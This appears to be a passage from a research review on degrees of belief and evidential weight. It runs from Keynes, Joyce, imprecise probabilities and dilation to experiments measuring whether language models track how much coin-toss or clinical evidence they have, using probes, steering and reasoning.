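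Researchers often suggest that models know more than their outputs show, and Armstrong and colleagues report strong support for this on multiple-choice questions. Across five models, their correctness direction chose the right answer to science exam questions more often than token probabilities did, by 9.7 to 32 percentage points. But the baseline scored the probability of each answer's exact wording, which put it at a disadvantage because phrases with the same meaning compete for probability. The direction's advantage also disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. When the researchers used the direction to choose among five answers the model had written to each trivia question, the chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% when the model wrote the most probable token at each step. Choosing a right answer whenever the five included one would have scored 46.7%.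 The researchers attribute the result to a mismatch in format, because the direction came from short exam answers and the model's own answers were longer and more varied.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, published in October, used a much stronger baseline. They trained a classifier on the question, the answer's text and length, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers, then measured how much activations improved it:

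| Gain in AUROC from adding activations | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the identifier of a security weakness or attack technique | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple-choice questions on security | 0.029 | 0.060 |

All four gains were reliably above zero, though Llama's larger gain fell to 0.039 when the classifier also used the full text of the response. The tiny gains on identifiers are weak evidence about activations in general. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the identifier already had an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement.

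A correctness probe can also score well just by recognising hard questions, like the "unknown" feature that predicts errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little to predictions across questions beyond a baseline that included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

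*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models wrote free answers, ten features of the visible text matched or beat activation probes at telling right answers from wrong ones. It then removed such clues with a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions were real endpoints from other puzzles, so a position alone didn't reveal whether it was wrong. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 at separating right from wrong positions and the model's own output scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54. The activations held clearly more information about correctness than the output only when the model had partly worked out where the ant was.

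## Can a degree of belief be described by one number?

One number is enough to price a single bet, but it doesn't determine how a belief should change with new evidence. Suppose two people each have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads on the next toss, one after watching two tosses and the other after watching forty. A run of heads should raise the first person's credence much more than the second's. Some philosophers think a person's other credences already account for this difference. Others think a credence should sometimes be a range instead of a number.

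### Keynes on probability and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised this question in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He treated a probability as a relation between a conclusion and a body of evidence, and its size depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but Keynes observed that "something seems to have increased in either case". He called this quantity the weight of the argument. He said, as a metaphor, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference.

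Keynes's example uses two urns of black and white balls. The first contains equal numbers of each, and the proportions in the second are unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but the argument for that probability has more weight for the first urn.

Keynes denied that an argument with more weight is more likely to be right. If a conclusion has a probability of 0.7 and further evidence lowers it to 0.4, the original figure was still correct given the earlier evidence. He also thought that a statement and its negation always have the same weight, because evidence that comes close to proving one comes equally close to disproving the other.

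Evidence can add weight without changing the probability. If someone sees one head in two coin tosses and then 19 heads in 38 more, their credence stays at 0.5. Keynes allowed for this by counting evidence as relevant if any part of it bears on the conclusion, even when the effects of the parts cancel out.

Keynes did not propose a second number to go with every probability. He thought people can compare the weights of two arguments only in special cases, such as when both have the same conclusion and one uses all of the other's evidence and more. He was "uncertain as to how much importance to attach to" the idea. He found it hard to think of a clear case where weight should affect a decision, and he saw no principle for deciding how much evidence to gather before acting. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) describes how he returned to the subject in his *General Theory*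 (1936), where he explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable" and referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

Peden (2018) points out that "weight of evidence" sometimes also means how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that lawyers use it for the balance of evidence about guilt, which is close to the opposite of what Keynes meant.

### Balance, weight and specificity

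In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce also distinguished the balance of evidence (how decisively it favours a proposition) from its weight (how much of it there is) and its specificity (how well it distinguishes the proposition from the alternatives).

Suppose the question is whether a car that left the scene of an accident was black. If a hundred witnesses say only that it was dark, their evidence has considerable weight but little specificity, because it fits a navy car just as well. More testimony like this would not help much, but one witness who read the number plate could provide much more specific evidence. A measure of only the quantity of evidence would therefore omit its specificity, which is important here.

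### Two coins with the same credence

To put numbers on weight, suppose that a coin has some fixed but unknown chance *x* of landing heads, and that before any tosses every value of *x* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This assumption is a uniform prior. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, Bayes' theorem gives a new distribution over *x*, whose height at each point is proportional to

x^h (1 − x)^(n−h)

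Statisticians call this distribution Beta(h + 1, n − h + 1). Its average, (h + 1)/(n + 2), is the credence that the next toss will land heads. This formula is Laplace's law of succession.

| | 1 head in 2 tosses | 20 heads in 40 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over the chance of heads | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(21, 21) |
| Credence in heads on the next toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Range containing the middle 95% | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
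| Credence after one further head | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Credence after 16 further tosses, 12 of them heads | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The curve for Beta(2, 2) is a low hump. Its height is 1.5 in the middle and still 0.54 at chances of 0.1 and 0.9, so a heavily biased coin remains quite possible. The curve for Beta(21, 21) is a narrow peak, with a height of 5.1 in the middle, only 0.16 at 0.3 and 0.7, and practically zero at 0.1 and 0.9. About 30% of Beta(2, 2) lies between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with about 80% of Beta(21, 21).

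The narrower distribution moves less because the new credence is a weighted average of the old credence and the proportion of heads in the new tosses, with the old credence counting as n + 2 tosses. In the first case it counts as 4 tosses, so the 16 new tosses get 80% of the weight. In the second case it counts as 42, so the new tosses get only 28%. So if two people start from the same prior and their distributions have the same average, the narrower distribution is based on more tosses.

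### Concentration, resilience and intervals

The width of a person's Beta distribution over the possible chances is one way to model the weight of their evidence. A narrower distribution means more weight.

A second approach looks at how stable a credence is. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who developed the idea in the late 1970s mainly to analyse objective chance, called this stability resilience. For a proposition *A* and a chosen set of possible findings *e*, a simple version is

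resilience = 1 − max_e |P(A) − P(A | e)|

where P(A | e) is the credence in *A* after learning *e*. If the findings are the possible results of the next toss, the resilience is 0.90 after two tosses and about 0.99 after forty. Dies and colleagues' stability measure for language models, which conditions one belief on many other statements, belongs to the same family.

A third approach uses a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The lowest and highest values that the functions give a proposition are its lower and upper probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a group of avatars, each with its own precise credences, and notes that statisticians, psychologists and economists also use models of this kind.

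For the coin, the statistician Peter Walley suggested starting from every Beta distribution whose two parameters add up to a fixed number *s*. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the credence in heads covers the range

h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s)

If s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any tosses, 0.25 to 0.75 after one head in two tosses, and 0.48 to 0.52 after twenty heads in forty. Its width, s/(n + s), depends only on the number of tosses, n. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, working in a different system of his own, proposed measuring weight by the degree of imprecision, and Peden defends this proposal.

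### Where the measures disagree

The three measures agree about the two coins, but they can disagree about whether a single toss adds weight to the evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and then tails. With a uniform prior, the tail lowers the credence in heads from 0.91 to 0.83. The Beta distribution gets wider, with its standard deviation rising from 0.083 to 0.103. But Walley's range narrows slightly, from 0.18 to 0.17, and the most that one further toss could change the credence falls from 0.076 to 0.064. The evidence therefore seems to have lost weight if we measure it by concentration, but to have gained some if we measure it by the interval or by resilience.

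Keynes would have agreed with the latter, because a relevant toss can only add weight. He made a similar point about "probable error", an older measure of spread. A small probable error often goes with plentiful evidence, but he gave an example where further evidence made it larger.

Concentration also adds little when the proposition is about the past. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025), Amy wonders whether her package has arrived. The objective chance that it has is already 0 or 1. If her credence is *p*, her distribution over chances puts *p* on 1 and 1 − *p* on 0. The variance is p(1 − p), so *p* alone determines it. Most of the statements that truth probes score also have a chance of 0 or 1. For example, the chance that Riga is in Latvia is already 1, so any uncertainty about that statement concerns something other than a chance.

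Resilience can apply to such statements, but it depends on which evidence is considered. A person who knows that a coin is fair will keep a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads, however many earlier tosses they hear about, but seeing how the coin landed will change that credence to 0 or 1.

Resilience can also be low when the evidence is complete. In another version of the story, which Lennertz takes from Jason Konek, a mathematician tells Amy that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true. Her evidence is conclusive, but she doesn't know whether the statement is true, so a credence near 0.5 seems reasonable. A calculation could change it to 0 or 1 without any new facts about the package. She lacks the ability to work out what her evidence implies, and none of the three measures was designed to account for that.

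### How single numbers can encode weight

Defenders of precise credences accept that a single number for one proposition leaves out the weight of the evidence. They reply that a person's credences in many propositions, and in combinations of those propositions, together represent that weight.

The two coins show how. Before seeing any more tosses, the first person already has a credence of 0.60 in heads on the second of the next two tosses, given heads on the first. The second person's conditional credence is 0.51. Each conditional credence is a ratio of ordinary ones:

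P(second heads | first heads) = P(both heads) / P(first heads)

The first person therefore has a credence of 0.30 that both will land heads, and the second has about 0.256. Someone certain that the coin is fair would have 0.25. Each person's credences also determine the width of their Beta distribution, because its variance equals P(both heads) − P(heads)², which is 0.05 for the first person and about 0.006 for the second. So, at least in this example, the theory doesn't need to represent weight separately.

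Decisions seem to support this view. A ticket that pays $1 if the next toss lands heads has an expected value of 50 cents for both people. The difference between them matters when they can gather evidence first. Suppose each wins $1 for correctly guessing a toss, and can pay to watch one extra toss beforehand. Each would then guess whichever side came up in the extra toss. This raises the first person's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.60 and the second person's to 0.51, so the extra toss is worth up to 10 cents to the first and about 1 cent to the second. This seems to be the kind of case that Keynes had trouble finding. It also answers his question about when to stop gathering evidence, which is when the next piece costs more than its expected gain. Ordinary conditional credences are enough to work this out.

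People don't always bet this way. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people would rather bet on a draw from a box with 50 red and 50 green balls than on a draw from a box with unknown proportions, whichever colour they bet on. No single credence in red explains this, because someone whose credence in red is below 0.5 for the unknown box must have a credence in green above 0.5, and should prefer that box when betting on green. The preference could be a reasonable response to the weight of evidence.

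However, people can also give too much weight to how knowledgeable they feel. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) describes experiments by Tversky and Chip Heath on people who considered themselves experts in either politics or football. They preferred betting on their own predictions in their strong subject to betting on a lottery with the same stated probability of winning. The lottery would have won about 70% of the time and their predictions won about 60%, so the preference cost them around 15% of their expected winnings.

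### Why some philosophers prefer a range

The argument from conditional credences shows that a probability function can encode weight, but not that the evidence justifies what it encodes. Suppose someone starts with the prior Beta(21, 21) and has never seen the coin. Their credences about future tosses are the same as those of the person who started with a uniform prior and watched forty tosses. They will be just as slow to learn, but have no evidence to justify it. So conditional credences show how strongly a person will resist new evidence, but not whether that resistance comes from earlier evidence or from an initial assumption.

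A uniform prior is an assumption too. In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), Joyce considers a coin from a factory that can produce any bias, with no information about how often it produces each one. A uniform prior makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely in a hundred tosses. The credence in fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, just above the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Someone with this prior should therefore prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to the same bet on rolling a one. It's hard to see how complete ignorance about the factory could justify such an exact comparison. Keynes had mocked the "astonishing powers" of the law of succession, which uses the same prior to get so much out of so little.

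Joyce holds that unspecific evidence requires an unspecific credal state. This state should be represented by the set of all credence functions that the evidence doesn't rule out, and the person should make only the comparisons that every function in the set supports. This is a stronger case for imprecision than the fact that people can't introspect their credences to several decimal places, because it would apply even to someone who could.

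But if the set includes every prior, evidence may never narrow the range of probabilities. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this problem, which Roger White and Aron Vallinder have raised, as "inertia". If the set includes every Beta distribution, one member might begin as Beta(10000, 1). After twenty heads in forty tosses, it still gives heads a probability of 0.998, and its mirror image gives 0.002, so the range still runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Walley's model avoids this by fixing *s*, which sets how fast the range narrows. But no evidence about the coin determines the value of *s*, so choosing it is as arbitrary as choosing a single prior. After one head in two tosses, the range is 0.33 to 0.67 if *s* = 1 and 0.25 to 0.75 if *s* = 2.

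### When evidence widens the range

The best-known objection to imprecise credences is dilation, in which learning something widens the range of a credence. Suppose a friend tosses two coins out of sight. One is fair, so the credence that it landed heads is exactly 0.5. The other has an unknown bias, and the credence that it landed heads ranges from 0 to 1. The friend then reports only that the coins landed the same way up.

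Take one function from the set, which gives the unknown coin a probability *x* of heads. The probability that both coins landed heads is 0.5x, and the probability that both landed tails is 0.5(1 − x), so

P(fair coin heads | same) = 0.5x / [0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)] = x

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the credence in the fair coin goes from exactly 0.5 to that whole range. If the friend had reported that the coins landed differently, the credence would have been 1 − *x*, which has the same range. The person therefore knows in advance that either report will make their credence as vague as possible.

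This seems to conflict with the value of free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with precise credences who maximises expected gain should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. With imprecise credences, a person who would have accepted a slightly favourable bet on the fair coin might no longer accept it after hearing either report, and might even pay not to hear one.

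Joyce replies that dilation is the right response, because the report ties the fair coin to the unknown one, and a credence in the first now depends on a question the person has no information about. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion occur in a broader class of theories, which suggests that imprecise credences aren't the only cause. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the "Problem" of Dilation*, examine two ways to avoid the problem: changing the rule for updating credences, or excluding the sets that lead to dilation.

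Even if dilation is rational, the width of a range can't simply measure the amount of evidence. The friend's report is relevant, so it adds weight in Keynes's sense, yet it makes the range as wide as possible. Joyce's notion of specificity fits this case better than weight does, because there is more evidence about the fair coin than before, but it now allows any probability of heads from 0 to 1.

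### Turning down a certain gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that imprecise credences lead to bad decisions. He considers two bets on some proposition H, offered one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Anyone who accepts both bets wins $5 whether or not H is true, so a rational person who knows that both are coming should not refuse both. With a precise credence *x* in H, the expected gain is 15 − 25*x* dollars from A and 25*x* − 10 dollars from B. The first is positive when *x* is below 0.6 and the second when *x* is above 0.4, so at least one bet always has a positive expected gain.

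If the credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, however, the expected gain from A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that from B from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet has a positive expected gain under some functions in the set and a negative one under others. A permissive rule therefore allows the person to refuse A and then B, giving up a guaranteed $5.

One reply is to choose a plan for both bets together. Accepting both has a higher expected value than refusing both under every function in the set, so the person can decide in advance not to refuse both. Elga's challenge is that after refusing A, the person faces B with the same credences and possible winnings as if A had never been offered. If refusing B would have been rational in that case, a defender has to explain why the earlier offer matters. Some defenders think a person should stick to a plan, while others deny that two permissible choices must form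 a permissible sequence.

The objection challenges the rules for acting on imprecise credences more than the claim that evidence can be unspecific. Someone could accept Elga's conclusion about action, pick one function from the set when they have to bet, and still think the whole set better describes what their evidence supports. But they would then need to explain what purpose the other functions serve if they never affect a choice.

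### How people weigh evidence

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that people base their confidence mainly on the strength of the evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little on its weight. In their example, readers of a recommendation letter respond more to how warm it is than to how well the writer knows the candidate.

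An earlier manuscript of the study, which Tversky included in his 1990 report, describes an experiment with 16 Stanford students. The students imagined a coin that lands on one side three times out of five when spun, without knowing which side. They saw the results of 3 to 33 spins and gave the probability that the bias favoured heads. If both directions are equally likely at first, the correct odds after *h* heads and *t* tails are

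P(bias to heads) / P(bias to tails) = (3/2)^(h−t)

Only the difference between heads and tails matters, so three heads in three spins and ten in seventeen should produce the same confidence.

| Heads and tails | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 and 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 and 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students were overconfident after short, one-sided runs and much too cautious after long, mixed ones. The difference h − t equals the number of spins multiplied by the gap between the proportions of heads and tails, so both factors should count equally. But in a regression on the logarithms of these factors, the gap had a coefficient of 1.0 and the number of spins only 0.17.

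Tversky (1992) suggests that this bias also affects judgements outside the laboratory, such as predictions of one's own and other people's behaviour. In one study, students predicted how they would answer a poll on social and political issues. They were 81% confident on average and right 87% of the time. Another group predicted public events, such as football results, with 77% confidence and 62% accuracy. This may be because people know far more about themselves than about such events but don't adjust their confidence enough. The evidence is less direct than in the coin experiment, because no formula gives the weight of what someone knows about their own opinions.

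The weight in this experiment also differs somewhat from Keynes's. With only two possible biases, the correct probability depends partly on the number of spins, so a student who ignored that number would get the probability wrong. Keynes's weight can differ even between people who both have the correct probability, such as the one who has watched two tosses and the one who has watched forty. The students' answers therefore show that people misuse sample size when forming a credence. To test whether people keep track of weight separately, an experiment would need to give them samples of different sizes that justify the same credence, then measure how far each credence moves when the same new evidence arrives.

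## Do language models keep track of how much evidence they have?

Language models do not reliably keep track of how much evidence they have, at least when they answer without reasoning first. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models evidence about a coin in several forms and then showed them the same new tosses. The size of the change in the models' answers depended more on the form of the earlier evidence than on its amount. A separate study found that probes can partly recover the strength of the evidence for a medical claim, but mostly from the claim's wording.

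### Measuring the weight of a belief

Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the prediction a model gives now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. Researchers can see the content in a single answer, but to measure the weight they have to add new evidence and see how far the answer moves.

Suppose a prompt conveys that a proportion π of past tosses landed heads. The researchers add *m* new tosses, of which a proportion κ landed heads, and record the model's new prediction *p*. They repeat this with different proportions and fit

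p = c + aπ + Sκ

The slope *a* shows how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, and *S* shows how much the new evidence affects it. The weight is

w = m · a / S

An ideal observer should get the right answer from this formula. With a uniform prior, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the observer predicts

p = (64π + 16κ + 1) / 82

so a = 64/82, S = 16/82 and w = 16 × 64/16 = 64. The denominators cancel, so the strength of the prior makes no difference. An observer who treated the 64 tosses as if there had been only 20 would have slopes of 20/38 and 16/38, and a weight of 20. A model that squeezed all its predictions towards 0.5 would shrink both slopes equally, which leaves *w* unchanged.

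### Six ways to set a belief and two ways to read it

| Route | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Every outcome, in order | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The numbers of heads and tails | The number of tosses |
| Told rate | A source's report of the probability, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on how reliable the source is |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain probability | Infinite |
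| Steering | A record, plus a vector added to its activations | The same as for the record |
| Transplant | A short record, with activations copied from the end of a long one | The length of the long record |

Li and colleagues measure each belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next outcome in the text. The estimate is its answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads is on the next one. An ideal observer's continuation and estimate would agree, whichever question was asked.

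The models often didn't keep track of how much evidence they had. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continuation followed a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.74, but followed a rate the model was told with a slope of only 0.01. When the researchers instead asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, the model's estimate followed the rate it was told with a slope of 0.99 and the record with a slope of 0.02. Larger models were more consistent. Qwen3.8-27B's estimate followed a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.97, although the model counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time when asked to.

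### What 64 tosses are worth

In the simplest test, which needs no formula, Li and colleagues paired records of 64 tosses with summaries of 64 tosses, choosing pairs that led a model to nearly the same estimate for the next toss. They then added the same 16 new tosses to both. They tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In four, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only Qwen3-32B moved both estimates equally, and by about the right amount.

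The table gives the weights for these six models and three larger ones. Every figure should be 64.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
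| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models give 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the evidence is presented as a record, and of 9 to 151 when it is presented as a summary. The three largest models are no more accurate than the others, missing the correct value by an average factor of 2.5, compared with 2.1 for the rest.

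A figure close to 64 can also be a coincidence. In the three smallest models, the weight of a summary hardly depended on the number of tosses it stated. Raising that number from 8 to 64 should have multiplied the weight by 8, but the actual factor ranged from 0.7 to 3.5, depending on the model and the question.

Some of the weights are averages over very different answers. Given a summary and 16 new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion unchanged in 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses. Its weight of 100 therefore averages answers that ignore the new tosses with answers that use them, and doesn't mean that the model updates only slightly each time.

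Small changes in the prompt also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B didn't revise a rate it had been told when asked about the next 100 tosses, but it treated the same rate as worth 54 tosses of evidence when asked about only the next one. The position of new tosses also affected how the model continued the record. The slope was 0.36 when sixteen new tosses were on a separate line, and zero when they were at the end of the record's own line. An ideal observer's slope would be 0.20 in both cases.

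Proprietary models came closer to the correct weight. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 64, whether it was given a record or a summary, while GPT-6 Sol treated them as worth 67 to 72 as a record but only 39 to 49 as a summary. Li and colleagues used a slightly different prompt for these models, but the prompt doesn't explain their better results, because Qwen3-235B's weights still ranged from 16 to 103 with it. The poor results for the open models therefore don't show a limit that applies to all language models. But researchers can't see how the proprietary models produce their answers, so these models may also be working out the counts before they reply.

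### Writing the counts down

When Li and colleagues let three of the open models reason before answering, the difference between records and summaries almost disappeared. Without reasoning, 64 tosses counted as 17 to 30 when presented as a record and as 16 to 107 when presented as a summary. With reasoning, they counted as 58 to 67 in either form.

In their written reasoning, the models counted the old heads and tails or copied the counts from the summary. In 94 to 99% of cases, they then added the new tosses and computed a single proportion. When they miscounted, their answers reflected the error. Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the written and true counts implied different answers in 183 cases, and the model's answer matched the written count in 179 of them.

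This method requires long reasoning, with a median of 1,926 to 11,149 tokens for a 64-toss record, depending on the model. It also works only for evidence that a model can count. When a source told the models a rate, they used several different rules, such as ignoring the source once new tosses arrived or combining its figure with the tosses.

### Does a steered answer survive new evidence?

Steering can change a model's answer without giving it any evidence. Li and colleagues took the difference in average activations between coin-toss records with 75% heads and records with 25%. They added this vector once, at the end of a 16-toss record. In most settings, this changed the model's continuation about as much as swapping one kind of record for the other. They then appended either 16 new tosses or a passage about a town library, and measured what share of the effect remained.

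| Share of the effect remaining | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real record, after 16 new tosses | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Steering, after 16 new tosses | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| Steering, after the library passage | 1.56 to 1.66 | 1.00 to 1.07 | 0.59 to 0.60 |

In the two smaller models, new tosses removed most of the steering effect but the library passage did not, so the new evidence undid the steering, rather than the extra text alone. In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered answer held up at least as well as one based on a real record.

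One possible reason is the design of Qwen3.8-27B. Three quarters of its layers replace attention to earlier tokens with a running state that passes from token to token, so a change to the activations may carry forward. But it is the only model of this kind that the researchers steered, and it is also larger and newer than the other two models they steered. They couldn't run the test on the remaining three models because those models' continuations didn't follow the records well enough.

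Researchers more often add a steering vector at every token. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula in which this kind of steering adds a constant to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A constant that raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.75 would also raise one from 0.25 to 0.50. New evidence can still change the prediction, but the formula adds the same constant however much evidence there is.

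Li and colleagues also tried to make the models give short records more weight by changing their activations. They computed the difference in average activations between 64-toss and 8-toss records and added it to the 8-toss records, at up to twice its natural size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short records were still worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a 64-toss record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they were worth 2 to 3, compared with 21. Copying activations from the last one or four tokens of a long record into a short one didn't increase its weight either. These experiments rule out only one direction and a few tokens as the place where the models represent the amount of evidence, which could still be represented nonlinearly or across all the tokens of the record.

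### Do models re-read the evidence each time?

Li and colleagues propose that the models work out each answer afresh from the earlier text they attend to, without keeping a count of their evidence. This would explain why a record and a summary carry different weight, since their text differs. It would also explain why new tosses undo steering, since no text supports the steered answer, and why the question matters, if the question changes what the models attend to.

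To test this, the researchers prevented all the text after a 64-toss record from attending to the first 48 tosses in Llama-3.1-8B, but left the record's own activations unchanged. The activations for the last 16 tosses could still have carried a running count, because the model computed them while it could attend to the earlier tosses. But the record's weight fell from 14.4 tosses to 4.2, and its effect on the prediction fell to about a third of its original size. This fits the re-reading account, although the researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test for a separate store of weight.

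The general claim is better supported than its details. Before running the three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. Two were that weight would depend on the question and on the form of the evidence, and these held in five of six cases. The other five were about the exact pattern, and these held in only three of the eight cases the researchers could evaluate.

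Transformers plausibly re-read the evidence, because attention handles all the earlier tokens in parallel. An ideal observer instead updates after each observation, starting from the result of the previous update. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that transformers trained on artificial sequences carry out a partial form of Bayesian updating that fits the constraint of parallel processing.

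All of Li and colleagues' experiments concern a coin and put the evidence in the prompt, but truth probes are usually applied to facts a model learned in training, such as that Riga is in Latvia. The model has no text to re-read for these facts, so the re-reading account doesn't explain how firmly it holds them. Dies and colleagues' results suggest that some learned beliefs are easier to dislodge than others, but they don't suggest that the difference depends on how much training text supported each belief. Li and colleagues propose fine-tuning two models to make the same prediction, one on examples and the other on the probability itself, and then comparing how quickly each revises its prediction.

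### Decoding belief states from activations

Other researchers look for beliefs directly in activations. They often use a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Someone who knows how the process works can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. These probabilities are called a belief state. If there are three hidden states, the belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle.

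*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) proposes that a transformer trained to predict the next symbol will learn to represent and update belief states. Shai (2024), in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, reports that these states are linearly represented in the residual stream, even when they form an intricate fractal. The decoded states also contain information about the whole future, not just the next symbol.

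Information about the whole future would have to include weight, because the observer who had seen two tosses and the observer who had seen forty agreed about the next toss but not about the chance of two heads in a row. So a transformer can in principle represent weight, at least for a process it has trained on.

It is less clear that ordinary language models keep track of how much evidence a prompt contains. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Its activations lay along one smooth curve as the distribution's mean changed and along another as its spread changed.

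The spread here measures how much the numbers vary, not how uncertain the model is about their mean. Suppose the numbers have a standard deviation of 100. An ideal observer could estimate the mean to within about 10 after seeing 100 numbers and within about 3 after 1,000, but its prediction for the next number would be almost the same in both cases. The curves therefore show what Li and colleagues call the content of the model's belief, but not its weight.

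In another experiment, which does bear on weight, Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched the mean to 700. After 300 of the new numbers, an ideal observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would estimate the mean at only about 392. The model moved to the new mean much faster, so the first 1,000 numbers had little weight. This may be sensible, since distributions can change, and the model adapted even faster when the researchers switched the mean back and forth repeatedly. That justification doesn't apply to the coin experiments, where the prompt stated that the probability of heads was fixed.

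Steering in a straight line between the activations for 300 and 700 also made the predicted distribution too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to its correct value. A vector meant to change what a model predicts can therefore also change how uncertain its prediction looks.

A probe may decode a belief state that the model's predictions don't depend on. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that a probe could recover the correct belief about a three-state process almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. But when good prediction required combining noisy observations over a long context, the model performed about as well as a simpler method based on short runs of symbols.

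Later work makes the tests more realistic. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Balcells and colleagues, *Large language models develop belief state geometry in-context*, as another example of decoding beliefs from a model as it continues a stream of evidence. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a way to generate ordinary-looking text by steering a language model with one of eight hidden features at a time. Because the researchers know how the features alternate, they can calculate the correct belief at every token and compare it with the belief they decode.

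### Probing for the strength of medical evidence

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked whether activations show how strong the published evidence for a medical claim is. The dataset had 45,134 claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had evidence grades, which were converted to a common scale of high, moderate, low and very low. A linear probe on each of 22 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, predicted the grade from the activation at the end of each claim. The models were also asked separately to state the grade.

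The probes had a median AUROC of 71.8 out of 100.

| Median across models | Probe | Stated grade, no examples given | Stated grade, eight examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the correct grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The accuracy figures make the probe look better than it is. Always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade, while choosing among the four grades at random would be right 25% of the time. The probe still did better than the models' own statements on AUROC and rank correlation, which don't give high scores for always answering "low".

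The stated grades may also have been an unfair test. About 96% of the graded claims report findings from single trials, which the study graded by ranking the trials by estimated risk of bias. Claims from the lowest-risk group were graded "moderate", those from the middle group "low" and those from the highest-risk group "very low". A doctor who read only one sentence about a trial's result would probably struggle to guess the trial's group.

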